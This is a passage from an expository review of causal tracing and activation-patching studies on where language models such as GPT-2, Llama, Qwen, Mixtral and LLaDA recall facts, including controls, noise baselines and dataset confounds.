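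The constant gave a more selective map of the attention layers than noise did. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas no five-layer window recovered more than 20.2% with noise. In windows centred on layers 15 to 23, where attention at the last token seems to matter little, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Restoring attention layer 30, 32 or 34 alone recovered more than 8%, so some of the late effect is visible without a window.

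Here noise makes the patching effects look less localised, whereas in Zhang and Nanda's MLP experiment it produced the sharper peak. Li and Janson's highlighted figures are for attention, mostly at the end of the prompt. They locate the late site better, but do not show whether the MLP peak at the last subject token remains with a different baseline.

### Patched states the model would not normally produce

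A swap gives the model a normal prompt, but the patched run may still contain abnormal states. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with two-coordinate states that normally lie within a circle of radius r. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the edge of the circle. Patching the second coordinate of (0, r) into (r, 0) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41r from its centre.

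Something similar can happen when an experimenter restores one MLP output. The model adds this output from the clean run to a residual stream from the corrupted run, producing a sum that neither prompt alone would produce. Grant and colleagues measured the effect of three common interventions on real models and found that all three moved states away from their natural distribution. They stress that this does not by itself invalidate the methods. The shift is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later layers, but harmful if it activates a hidden pathway that the model doesn't use on ordinary prompts.

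Some interventions keep the model's internal states close to normal. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that patching, noising and steering (adding a chosen vector to a state) in Google's Gemma 3 left states with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the clean ones and lengths within the usual range. The states drifted about as much at a neighbouring control token, but the same interventions had a markedly different effect on the model's stated confidence there, which generic disruption would not easily explain. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), by contrast, steering in a straight line tended to produce predictions that did not fit the intended distribution, while following the curve along which natural states lie kept the outputs closer to it.

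However, distance from normal states is an imperfect guide. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) looked instead at what happens in the layers after a patch. In four unmodified models with up to 7 billion parameters, they replaced the whole residual-stream state at one token with the state from a matched prompt. When this produced the expected answer, the result never depended heavily on later MLP neurons leaving their normal range.

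That is reassuring for subject swaps, but the tasks were limited to grammatical agreement, pronouns and name completion. The check also almost never detects unusual combinations of neuron activations that are each within their normal range. Liu and Chen took all their patched states from ordinary prompts, so their result does not extend to runs corrupted with Gaussian noise.

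## Which token is patched, and how the question is worded

A different token seems to matter when an experimenter changes how the prompt asks about the subject instead of corrupting the subject. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, studied facts that a model could complete after one wording but not after another. Patching the last token of the failing prompt recovered nearly all the answers, while patching the subject recovered none.

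The failing prompt in this experiment still names the subject correctly, so the model is missing something else. The result therefore need not contradict the 2022 map, where the largest early effect was at the end of the subject.

### One fact, two wordings

Jang and colleagues made up 2,000 pairs of countries and capitals, so the model had to learn every fact during the experiment. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model from 2023, in two stages. In the first stage, one copy read 1,000 of the facts only as statements ("The capital of A is B."). The other copy read the same facts in five forms, including a question and answer and a line such as "Capital of A: B." In the second stage, both copies read identical text, which gave the remaining 1,000 facts only as statements.

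The table gives the share of exact answers on 300 of the second-stage facts, averaged over eight training runs.

| Prompt | Copy trained on statements only | Copy trained on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| - Capital of X is | 0.948 | 0.985 |
| The capital of X: | 0.024 | 0.993 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.000 | 0.977 |

The two copies learned the new facts about equally well, but the statement-only copy almost never produces them after a colon. Its score on the last prompt stayed at 0.000 even with four times as much training on the facts. The end of the prompt matters most. Changing the colon to "is" raised the score to 0.948, while adding 30 tokens of unrelated text at the start made little difference. The words before the ending also have some effect. The statement-only copy scored 0.891 on "The capital in X is" but only 0.085 on "The chief city in X is".

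A benchmark that used only the colon prompts would conclude that this copy never learned the facts.

### The different-fact control

In the patching experiment, Jang and colleagues ran the statement-only copy on "- Capital of X:" and replaced the residual stream at the last token with a state from a donor prompt ending in "is". They patched one layer at a time across roughly the first quarter of the model, and kept the patched state in place while the model generated its answer. They also varied the donor prompt.

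| Donor prompt | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is (same fact) | 0.948 | 0.963 | 0.779 |
| The capital of another country is | 0.948 | 0.951 | 0.701 |
| The currency of X is | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.757 |
| The weather today is | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.018 |
| None (random vector of equal length) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The second row is the important control. Suppose the original prompt asks for the capital of X, which is Y, and the donor prompt asks for the capital of another country, V, which is W. After patching, the model answers Y about 95% of the time. If the patched state contained a recalled fact, the model should answer W. It should probably also answer W if the state contained only the identity of V, because later layers could look up V's capital. The donor prompt doesn't mention X or Y, so the patch can't have supplied the fact that Y is the capital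 of X. It must have supplied something the two prompts share, which is the way they ask for an answer.

At layer 0, the patched-in state only has to come from the word "is", because patching there replaces one token's embedding with another's, which is the same as changing that token in the prompt. By layer 6, the state also has to come from a prompt about a country, although almost any country works.

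The state also doesn't seem to specify which attribute to retrieve, because a prompt about currencies works almost as well as one about capitals. This is weaker evidence than the different-fact control, since the model had learned only capitals for these countries and had no currency to output instead.

Jang and colleagues also reproduced most of the effect without a donor fact. They subtracted the last-token state of "The value of X:" from that of "The value of X is" and added the difference to the failing run, which raised the score from 0.000 to 0.921.

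In Pythia-410M, the reverse patch, from the colon prompt into the working statement, lowered the score from 0.997 to 0.023, so this state is both enough to restore the answer and necessary for it. The evidence that the state is necessary is weaker in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer model, where the same reverse patch only lowered the score from 0.999 to 0.550. Qwen2.5-1.5B also answered 60% of the colon prompts with no patch, so it probably has other ways of detecting the request.

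### When a zero at the subject is informative

Patching the last token of the country's name left the score at 0.000 at every layer tested. This doesn't show that the country token is unimportant for recall. Both prompts name X, so the failing run already has an intact state for it, which leaves the patch nothing to restore. (Jang and colleagues list only last-token states as donors. If they inserted one of those at the country token, they would have overwritten the name, and a zero would be just as unsurprising.)

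The different-fact control suggests that the model gets its information about X from the country token. In "- Capital of X:", the colon directly follows the name, so after the experimenter overwrites the colon's state with one from a prompt about V, only the name's tokens still carry information about X. The model must therefore retrieve it from them through attention in the layers after the patch, as Geva and colleagues' account of recall would predict.

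A zero effect from patching the subject is more informative in an experiment from *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026), which puts the fact in the prompt. The clean prompt is "My dog's name is Pepper. What's my dog's name?", and the model completes "Your dog's name is". The corrupted prompt replaces "Pepper" with "Rocky". Jumle patched either the word "dog" in the question or the name itself, and measured how much of the logit difference between the two names this restored.

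Patching "dog" recovered 0.00 of the difference at every layer, in both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3.5-2B. The patch could have worked here because the question comes after the name, so the model could have copied "Pepper" into the state of "dog", much as it gathers properties at the end of "Space Needle". It evidently didn't copy the name, although Jumle notes that "dog" may still hold a pointer to where the name is.

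Patching the name recovered 1.00. This is guaranteed in the lowest layers, because the name is the only token that differs between the prompts. The later layers are more informative, because the effect stays at 1.00 until late in the model, and in Qwen3.5-2B falls sharply only at layer 19 of 24. The rest of the prompt apparently does not carry the name's information until then. Jumle also blocked attention from the answer position in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Blocking attention to "dog" removed none of the benefit of having the fact in the prompt, while blocking attention to "Pepper" removed 59% of it, and only in the last five layers.

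Jumle tested only seven facts, on small models, but the results suggest that the answer is not always located at the end of the subject. When the prompt states the fact, the model reads the answer from the tokens that state it.

### From request to answer at the last token

Jang and colleagues patched only the early layers. *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar control from the middle of the model to the end. The dataset has 4,411 factual and mathematical items, each with an original question and versions that change its phrasing, format, context or language. Shi, Li and colleagues patched the last token of a changed version with the state from an original question about either the same item or a different item of the same relation. The table shows how often the model recovered the right answer to the changed question.

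| Depth in the model | Donor: same item | Donor: different item | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–50% | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| 50–75% | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Last quarter | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.80 |

The choice of item the donor state comes from hardly matters just before the middle of the model, as in the early layers of Pythia-410M, but it matters a great deal in the last quarter. Shi and colleagues conclude that late states carry information specific to the item. The control supports this, although the model may have retrieved that information earlier.

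Their score also counts only one answer as a success. When the control fails in the last quarter, the model may be giving the donor's answer, or the patch may have damaged the run. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by changing both the subject and the relation, then checking which of four answers the model gives. For example, the receiving prompt could be "The Space Needle is in the city of" and the donor prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of".

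| Answer after patching the last token | What the patched state seems to carry |
|---|---|
| Seattle | Nothing that changes the answer |
| United States | The request for a country |
| Paris | The subject, but not the request |
| France | Both, or the finished answer |

*Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023) used this kind of design on 18 models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 2 70B, and on 15 tasks. Most of the tasks put the answer in the prompt, for example in a short story that mentions a city and a character's name and job, but two ask for facts from memory. The donor and receiving prompts can have different stories and questions.

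In Pythia-2.8B, patching the last token's state at layers before 13 had no effect. At layers 15 and 16, the model answered the donor's question using the receiving prompt's story, as accurately as it normally answers questions. Variengien and Winsor call this request patching. After layer 27, the model usually gave the donor's own answer. Request patching succeeded, meaning that the model gave the expected answer at least 70% of its normal probability, in 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task they tested. It worked even when the donor prompt put the question before the story and the receiving prompt put it after, so the patched state carries more than the wording of the question.

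Patching the last token at early layers did nothing in the Pythia-2.8B experiments but restored almost every answer in those of Jang and colleagues, probably because of how the prompts end. The Pythia-2.8B prompts all end with the same words, so the last token's early-layer states are nearly interchangeable. Jang and colleagues' prompts about capitals end with either a colon or "is", and the early-layer states differ only because of that.

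The layers at which the request and the answer appear were similar across most tasks, but the attention heads that fetch the answer varied. Variengien and Winsor found one head in Pythia-2.8B that helps retrieve the city from a story when the city is Cusco but contributes little for other cities. A result about layers and positions may therefore generalise to prompts where a result about individual heads does not.

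For facts recalled from memory, Agarwal reports the same order in *Relation Before Entity* (2026). At the last token, relation information starts to control the output earlier than subject information does, by 31% to 44% of the model's depth. Subject information is available at the subject's own token from the earliest layers, but it affects the answer only once it reaches the last token. This fits the order Geva and colleagues found by blocking attention.

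A patch at one position can show what the state there carries, at that depth and for that pair of prompts. With a different-fact donor, it can also show that a successful patch did not supply the fact, as in the early layers of Pythia-410M. It can't establish where the model retrieved the fact. A strong late effect at the last token is compatible with retrieval at the subject, in the attention heads that read from the subject, or in later layers at the last token itself, and the effect would also appear if the model were only guessing. A missing effect counts against a position only if the two runs could have differed there. (If the subject is a single token, patching it also can't separate putting the name together from looking up what the name refers to.)

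### Moving a subject between questions

If the model gathers a subject's properties before it uses the relation, a hidden state from one question about the subject should also work in another. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*. In one example, they took a question about the programming language of the software project SLIB and replaced SLIB with JDeveloper, which Oracle Corporation developed in Java. They recorded how this changed the hidden states, then added that change halfway through the model to a question about the developer that still named SLIB. They compared the effect with actually replacing the name in the developer question.

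The comparison uses the log-probabilities of the two answers. Let δ₁ be the change in log P(Oracle) − log P(Java) in the developer question, and δ₂ the change in log P(Java) − log P(Oracle) in the language question. Chen and colleagues split the changes into two parts:

selective part = (δ₁ + δ₂) / 2

shared part = (δ₁ − δ₂) / 2

The selective part measures how far the model's output for each question moves towards that question's own answer. The shared part measures how far the outputs for both questions move towards the same answer, whichever attribute each question asks about.

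As an invented example, suppose that replacing the name moves both questions towards "Oracle", the developer question by 3 units and the language question by 1. Then δ₁ is 3 and δ₂ is −1, so the selective part is 1 and the shared part is 2. Now suppose a transferred state moves both questions by 2 units towards "Oracle". It misses each true change by 1, whereas predicting no change would miss by 3 and 1, an average of 2. The transfer therefore halves the average error but reproduces none of the difference between the questions.

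This resembles what Chen and colleagues found in small models. On their first 140 test questions, states from questions about the other relation removed 45% of the error in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 49% in Llama-3.2-1B. But in Llama-3.2-1B, the error in the selective part grew by 11.4%, so the transfer mostly reproduced the shared shift. In Qwen2.5-7B, the error in the selective part fell by about half.

The question that receives the patch also affects the result. Chen and colleagues also recorded the activation change in neutral prompts such as "Tell me about X." and added the same change to both questions. The selective error fell in 60 to 83 of 99 sets of questions, depending on the model. Since both questions received the same change, any movement towards their separate answers had to come from how the model processed it in each question. Random changes and changes from a different replacement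 had less effect.

The subject's tokens also become less sufficient at later layers. Chen and colleagues aligned the changed name and the words after it token by token, then transferred the change at different layers. Transferring it at the input reproduces the replacement exactly. Transferring it halfway through the model removed 46% to 70% of the error across six models. Near the last layer, the words after the name carried most of the effect of a real replacement, but changes to those words taken from a question about another relation removed much less of the error.

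The route from the subject to the answer differed between model families. When Chen and colleagues blocked attention from the answer positions to the subject's tokens in the upper half of the model, the Qwen and Llama models kept only 3% to 15% of the transfer's benefit, but the Gemma models kept more than half. In Gemma, much of the information had presumably already reached other tokens. Gemma-2-2B's results also depended on whether the prompt included the special token that normally marks the start of a text. The transfer removed 22% of the error without it and 58% to 68% with it.

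Even where the transfer removed much of the error, it rarely changed the generated text correctly. Chen and colleagues transferred the aligned change from a question about the other relation, then had the models generate their own answers. These matched the answers after a real replacement for only 5% to 23% of the questions.

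## Other model families: Llama, Qwen, mixture-of-experts and diffusion models

The first replications of the 2022 result used GPT-2, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which are similar in design. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues ran the same tests on 17 models from several families. They found that early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers in Qwen.

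Two models can produce different patching maps even if they recall facts in the same way, because they also differ in their tokenizers, their embedding scales and the facts they answer correctly. The tokenizer determines how names are split, and the embedding scale determines how much damage a given amount of noise does. A comparison between two families varies all three at once unless the experimenter holds some of them fixed.

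### Seventeen models and three tests

Choe and colleagues tested 17 models: four sizes of GPT-2, GPT-J, three Llama 3 models, five Qwen2.5 models and four distilled DeepSeek models. DeepSeek made the distilled models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its much larger R1. For each model, they sampled 100 CounterFact facts that the model completed correctly. They added noise three times the standard deviation of the subject embeddings, and focused on the last subject token.

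Their restoration and severing tests follow the 2022 study, but the severing test holds only one layer's output at its corrupted value. For the knockout test, they zeroed five adjacent attention or MLP layers at the last subject token. Like Geva and colleagues, they measured the share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens that relate to the subject. They also counted near-synonyms, using a separate language model to score how similar two words are. Their threshold of 0.7 accepts "computer" for "laptop" (0.71) but not "movie" for "cinema" (0.68).

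In the restoration test, the early MLP layers had large effects in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and the same-sized DeepSeek model distilled from Qwen, the early attention layers stood out instead. Choe and colleagues regard the GPT-2 XL result as confirming the 2022 study, although that study placed the site in the middle layers.

### Where the tests conflict

To choose which layers to sever, Choe and colleagues measured how unevenly the restoration effects are spread over a model's layers. They used the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists apply to incomes. With E(i) for the effect at layer i and L for the number of layers,

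G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |E(i) − E(j)| / (2L Σᵢ E(i))

G is 0 if all layers have the same effect and 0.75 if only one of four layers has any effect. In the two small Qwen-based models, the attention effects were concentrated in the fourth layer. Choe and colleagues then severed the layer of each type where the effect was most concentrated. The table shows how much of the indirect effect this removed.

| Model | Severing attention | Severing MLP |
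|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.32% | 69.52% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.82% | 89.40% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.25% | 83.55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.14% | 83.60% |

Qwen2.5-1.5B looks much like Llama-3.2-1B on this test. In both models, severing the MLP layer removes most of the effect, while severing the attention layer removes little.

Choe and colleagues argue that the severing test is at fault, because information can travel around a severed attention layer by other paths, whereas severing an MLP layer directly interrupts the processing at that token. They trust the knockout test more, in which zeroing early attention layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B substantially reduced the share of related tokens.

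However, the knockout removed five adjacent layers, which also blocks many of the alternative paths. The two tests may disagree because they disable different numbers of layers, not because one measures attention better. The knockout experiment also counted words related to the subject instead of measuring the probability of the right answer.

All three results could also be correct. Early attention layers in Qwen may prepare a representation of the subject that MLP layers then use to retrieve the subject's properties. Restoring the attention output would then help by giving the MLP layers better input, and zeroing several attention layers would hurt by giving them worse input. Severing one attention layer would matter little if the restored state already contained most of what attention had prepared, but severing an MLP layer would still block retrieval. On this account, Qwen would depend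 on early attention without storing its facts there. Choe and colleagues did not test this possibility, and they describe attention as storing a substantial part of Qwen's factual associations.

### Exceptions within families

The split between families is also less clear in the larger set of models. In GPT-2 Large, unlike the other GPT models, restoring early attention layers at the last subject token has a significant effect. Across the Qwen family, both attention and MLP layers have early effects in the restoration test, so Qwen differs from Llama only in degree.

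Results for Llama-3.2-3B conflict. Restoration points to early MLP layers, as in the other Llama models, but zeroing early attention layers reduces the share of related tokens most clearly. Choe and colleagues call the knockout results for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model distilled from Qwen inconsistent and do not explain them.

In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo traced the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B and found the opposite ranking, with MLP layers dominating the early site and attention making a secondary contribution. They used a different list of facts and restored ten layers at a time. Both groups found an early attention effect in Qwen models, but they disagree about whether it is the main one.

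These results also count against one explanation left open by Meng and colleagues' replications, that models with fewer layers rely more on early attention. GPT-2 Large, with 36 layers, shows a clear attention effect at the last subject token, but GPT-2 Small, with 12, and GPT-2 Medium, with 24, do not.

### Testing for a cause

Choe and colleagues tested whether early attention matters in Qwen because it joins the pieces of a name that the tokenizer has split. They built 100 new prompts with single-token subjects and adjusted the wording until all the models they compared gave the same predictions. On these prompts, GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B still showed early MLP effects, and the two small Qwen-based models still showed stronger early attention effects than the GPT models.

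This is the study's best-controlled comparison, because it fixes both the facts and the length of the subject. It also narrows down what the attention layers could be doing, because when the subject is a single noised token, they have no other part of the name to draw on. The tokens before the subject are identical in the clean and corrupted runs, so the information in the restored attention output must come from the subject token itself, which can attend to its own state, or from a change in how it attends to the words before it.

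In every model compared, single-token subjects also had larger effects at the next token, the first word of the relation. Choe and colleagues suggest that the model can't gather enough information about the subject at a single token, so some of this processing happens at the next one. Patching only the last subject token would miss this effect.

They then looked for a design feature that could explain the difference between families. The table shows five of the seven models they compared. The other two are DeepSeek models with the same dimensions as the Qwen models on which they are based.

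| Model | MLP hidden size | Attention heads in all layers | Vocabulary size | Early site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 6,400 | 1,200 | 50,257 | MLP |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8,192 | 512 | 128,256 | MLP |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14,336 | 1,024 | 128,256 | MLP |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8,960 | 336 | 151,936 | Attention |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13,824 | 1,920 | 152,064 | Attention |

Neither the size of the MLP layers nor the number of heads separates the two groups. Grouped-query attention, in which several heads share part of their computation, can't explain why Llama and Qwen differ either, because all the models except GPT-2 XL use it.

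Choe and colleagues also reject vocabulary size as the sole explanation, because Llama-3.2-1B has a vocabulary comparable to Qwen's but resembles GPT-2 XL. That argument is weaker, since both Qwen models have larger vocabularies than all the others. But the Qwen models also share many other features, including their developer and presumably much of their training data. The table has only one attention-centred family, so it can't separate these possibilities. Choe and colleagues conclude that the cause is probably some interaction between design and training.

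### Choosing one expert among many

In mixture-of-experts models, an MLP layer contains many smaller networks, called experts, instead of one large one. A router picks a few experts for each token, and their outputs are combined in a weighted sum. Restoring the whole layer's output therefore doesn't show whether one expert or several produced the effect.

In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) traced individual experts in two models. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each, eight of which are active per token. Mixtral 8x7B has 32 layers with eight experts each, two of which are active per token.

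They added noise to the subject's tokens and measured the logit difference between the true and false objects in CounterFact, such as "Virginia" and "Milan" for "Virginia State Route 33 is located in". They patched only the last token of the prompt, so their results concern the late site and don't show whether these models have an early site at the end of the subject's name.

When many layers and experts are tested, the largest average effect would look like a finding even if none were real, because the averages vary by chance. Lu and colleagues therefore split 256 usable facts for each model into two halves. They used the 128 discovery facts to choose a layer and an expert, then measured the effects of those choices on the 128 validation facts.

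Lu and colleagues used the discovery facts to select layer 44 in Qwen3 and layer 19 in Mixtral. Layer 44 was also the best layer on the validation facts, where restoring it raised the logit difference by 0.901, compared with 0.592 for the next-best layer. In Mixtral, layer 21 slightly outperformed layer 19 on the validation facts (0.496 against 0.457), so they treat layer 19 as part of a broader band.

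To choose an expert within the layer, they first required it to be active on at least 64 of the discovery facts. Otherwise, an expert could have won on the strength of one or two lucky cases. From the experts that qualified, they took the one whose patch raised the logit difference most on average. The patch for expert e is

contribution(e) = block output − block output with e's part removed

patch(e) = contribution(e) in the clean run − contribution(e) in the corrupted run

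They added this patch to the block's output in the corrupted run and kept the router's choices fixed, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the expert were missing and the router had to pick another.

Several experts in a layer might help equally, so a positive effect alone wouldn't show that the chosen expert helps more than the others. Lu and colleagues subtracted the average effect of other experts active in the same layer on the same prompt from the chosen expert's effect, and called the result specificity.

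| Effect on the validation facts | Qwen3, layer 44, expert 69 | Mixtral, layer 19, expert 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the whole block | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| Restoring the chosen expert | 0.463 | 0.099 |
| Specificity | 0.400 | −0.175 |
| Expert's share of the block's mean effect | 51.4% | 21.6% |

### One expert in Qwen3, a pair in Mixtral

Expert 69 might have had a larger effect in Qwen3 only because the router gave it more weight, so Lu and colleagues compared it with the active expert whose weight was closest. Patching expert 69 raised the logit difference by 0.513, while patching the matched expert raised it by 0.054. When they also scaled the two patches to the same length, the effects were 0.239 and 0.051. Much, but not all, of expert 69's original advantage therefore came from its patch being larger.

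The patch also has to come from the right fact. A patch for expert 69 taken from a different fact had an average effect of −0.032. Lu and colleagues selected the same expert under all 25 combinations of data split and activity threshold they tried, and in five further tests where they evaluated the expert on types of relation they had not used to choose it.

Still, expert 69 recovers only a small part of what the noise removes. The noise lowered the logit difference in Qwen3 by about 5.7 on average, so restoring the whole block recovered about 16% of the loss and restoring expert 69 about 8%. The patch made the right answer more probable for 67.2% of the facts, but never made it the model's top answer. The 51.4% in the table is therefore the expert's share of the block's small recovery, and does not mean that the expert holds half of the model's knowledge of these facts.

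The effect also varied widely by relation. It averaged 1.387 for places of work and 1.012 for headquarters, but only 0.018 for genres and 0.042 for positions. The expert may mainly help with places, though these groups contain only five to seven facts each. The test used only one wrong answer per fact, often an unrelated one such as Milan, so it can't show whether the expert distinguishes Virginia from other American states.

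In Mixtral, expert 6 did worse than the other active expert. When Lu and colleagues loosened their filters and collected 512 facts, their rule selected expert 6 again, and it had negative specificity even on the discovery facts, so the problem was not just a failure to generalise to new facts. The rule selects experts that are often active and have a large average effect, without comparing them with the others. Mixtral's router picks only two of the eight experts per token, so at most four could have been active on at least half of the discovery facts.

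Lu and colleagues next patched both experts that the router had picked in the clean run. This raised the logit difference by 0.461, about as much as restoring the whole block. That result was almost guaranteed, because the block's output is the sum of its active experts' contributions. A more informative result is that this pair did better by 0.303 than random pairs from the eight experts. But an expert that the router picked in neither run contributes nothing by definition, so many of those random pairs must have been weak baselines.

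A stricter comparison, possible for 70 facts, used only experts that were active in at least one of the two runs. The original pair scored 0.176 higher on average. Lu and colleagues conclude that the pair is specific even though the chosen expert isn't.

Lu and colleagues present Qwen3 and Mixtral as separate case studies. The difference may arise because Qwen3's 128 experts can have narrower roles than Mixtral's eight, but the models also differ in tokenizer, training and retained facts. To find 256 usable facts, Lu and colleagues had to go through 390 records for Qwen3 and 581 for Mixtral.

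### Diffusion models and Mamba

Masked diffusion models generate text by filling in blank positions over several steps, and every token can attend to tokens on both sides. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo compared two such models with autoregressive models of similar size: LLaDA-8B with Llama-3-8B, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B. They found the early MLP site at the last subject token in all four.

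The LLaDA result weakens the idea that the last subject token matters because it is the only token in the name that can attend to the whole name. In LLaDA, every token in the name can do this, but the effect still peaks at the last one. Dream might have inherited the pattern from Qwen2.5, because its training started from that model's weights, but LLaDA was trained from scratch.

Park and Jo found one exception among three further pairs. DiffuGPT-m, a small diffusion model made from GPT-2 Medium, peaks at the first subject token, though still in the early layers.

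Their MLP knockout, which zeroed ten layers at a time in otherwise undamaged runs, identified largely the same layers as tracing, with rank correlations of 0.95 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream. These models therefore also depend on those layers when the prompt is intact.

Mamba is further from GPT-2 in design. It has no attention layers and instead carries information forward in a state that it updates at each token. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) reports strong effects in the middle layers at the last subject token, and in later layers at the last token of the prompt. The effect at the last prompt token is expected here too. The effect at the subject token is more informative, but Mamba doesn't divide computation between attention and MLP layers as a transformer does. The results therefore match GPT-2's in token position and depth, but provide no evidence that MLP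 layers recall the fact.

### Unreadable traces and retained facts

Sometimes a trace is blank because the model doesn't produce the right answer even in the clean run, so patching has nothing to restore. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) traced the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" in six Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Only Pythia-12B gave a readable result. The smaller models gave "Seattle" a negligible probability in the clean run, so their traces cannot show where they would recall a fact they knew.

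In Pythia-12B, restoring any of the three subject tokens in the earlier layers substantially raised the probability of "Seattle", so the last subject token was not uniquely important. This result comes from one prompt and one noise sample. Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether the groups of layers involved in recall grow with a model's depth. They had only one readable Pythia trace, so they compared it with the published traces of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, models that differ in more than depth.

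Researchers usually avoid blank traces by keeping only the facts that a model answers correctly. But this gives each model its own test set, so one model may look different just because its facts are easier. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, the early site was weaker in the diffusion models than in their partners. To check whether fact difficulty explained this, Park and Jo grouped the facts by the probability of the right answer in the clean run, then compared the peak fraction restored within each group. The table shows two of their nine groups.

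| Probability in the clean run | Llama-3-8B | LLaDA-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 78% | 14% | 77% | 35% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 86% | 49% | 93% | 67% |

The diffusion model had the lower peak in every group, so differences in confidence can't explain the gap. Park and Jo conclude that recall is more spread out in diffusion models. But the facts within a group still differ between models, and the corruption may also spread further in a diffusion model. In Llama, the words before the subject stay clean because they can't attend to it. In LLaDA, they can attend to the noised subject and spread the noise to other positions, so restoring one position may leave more of the run corrupted.

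### Comparing effects at different noise levels

Results for two models may also differ because noise set to the same multiple of the embedding scale damages one more than the other. Lu and colleagues varied the noise in Qwen3 while keeping the layer and expert fixed, which shows how strongly raw effects depend on the noise level. The last column divides the expert's effect by the loss.

| Noise, as a multiple of the embeddings' standard deviation | Loss in logit difference | Effect of expert 69 | Fraction recovered |
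|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.259 | 0.098 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 4.909 | 0.406 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 5.697 | 0.459 | 8.1% |
| 4 | 6.004 | 0.478 | 8.0% |

The raw effect grows almost fivefold, while the fraction barely changes. Someone comparing raw effects in two models could therefore mistake weaker noise for a less important component.

Choe and colleagues measured effects as raw changes in probability, so the heights of their peaks are hard to compare between models. Their main finding is about the balance between attention and MLP layers within a model, with both measured from the same corrupted run. A poor choice of noise level would not change that balance if it only made every effect larger or smaller. It could still matter if noise disrupts attention more than MLP layers, and they did not repeat the test with subject swaps.

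### The same language model, given an image

Some of the models compared share nearly the same language model. In the restoration tests, most of the distilled DeepSeek models behaved like the Qwen or Llama models they were built on, so further training on R1's outputs did not seem to move the early site. Changing the form of the input had a larger effect in some vision models.

*Too Late to Recall* (2025) compares language models with vision models built on top of them. It uses attribution patching, which estimates the effects of many patches from gradients instead of running each patch separately. All the language models tested had an early site at the subject tokens, involving both MLP and attention layers, and a later site at the last token.

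When the subject appeared in an image instead, three LLaVA-type vision models showed only the later site. Their underlying language models had the early site when given the name as text, so its absence for images can't simply be inherited from them. The researchers suggest that these vision models can't use the early MLP layers that recall facts about a named subject. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed both sites for images as well as text, so the limitation doesn't apply to all vision models.

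## Correct answers that are not recall: what the test set contains

Most tracing studies keep only the facts that a model answers correctly. This ensures there is a right answer to restore, but not that the model recalled it. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have memorised where Lindgren was born, or it may only have learned that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden.

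In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025) inspected 1,209 CounterFact facts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly, which they treat as the basis of the 2022 result. They judged that 510 of these answers may rest on surface cues, and that the model is unlikely to have memorised 365 of the facts. They then built new datasets, called PrISM, to separate recall from other ways of producing an answer. When they traced each kind of answer separately, the middle MLP layers at the last subject token stood out clearly only for facts that the model seemed to have memorised.

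### Surface cues in CounterFact

Saynova and colleagues looked for three kinds of cue. A name cue is present if the model also gives the answer when asked where the name is common, as with "Giuseppe Angeli" and "Italy". A prompt cue is present if the model gives the answer when the prompt doesn't identify the subject, for instance when "He" or "It" replaces the name. Both tests count the answer as given if it is among the ten most likely next tokens. The third kind, where the answer repeats part of the subject's name, did not occur in these facts.

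They used each subject's average Wikipedia page views in 2019, with a cut-off of 1,000, to estimate which facts the model had memorised. The table combines their counts, which cover 1,181 of the 1,209 facts.

| Page views | Cue found | No cue found |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 | 172 | 193 |
| Above 1,000 | 338 | 478 |

The two suspect groups together contain 703 distinct facts, 172 of which are in both. Only 478 facts, about 40% of the set, have a popular subject and no detected cue.

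The cue filters found a cue for 47% of the facts with unpopular subjects and 41% of those with popular ones, so page views and the filters' results are nearly unrelated here. Saynova and colleagues nonetheless argue that the overlap supports using the two together. A cue shows only that the model could have guessed the answer. The model may both associate Lindgren's name with Sweden and know where she was born.

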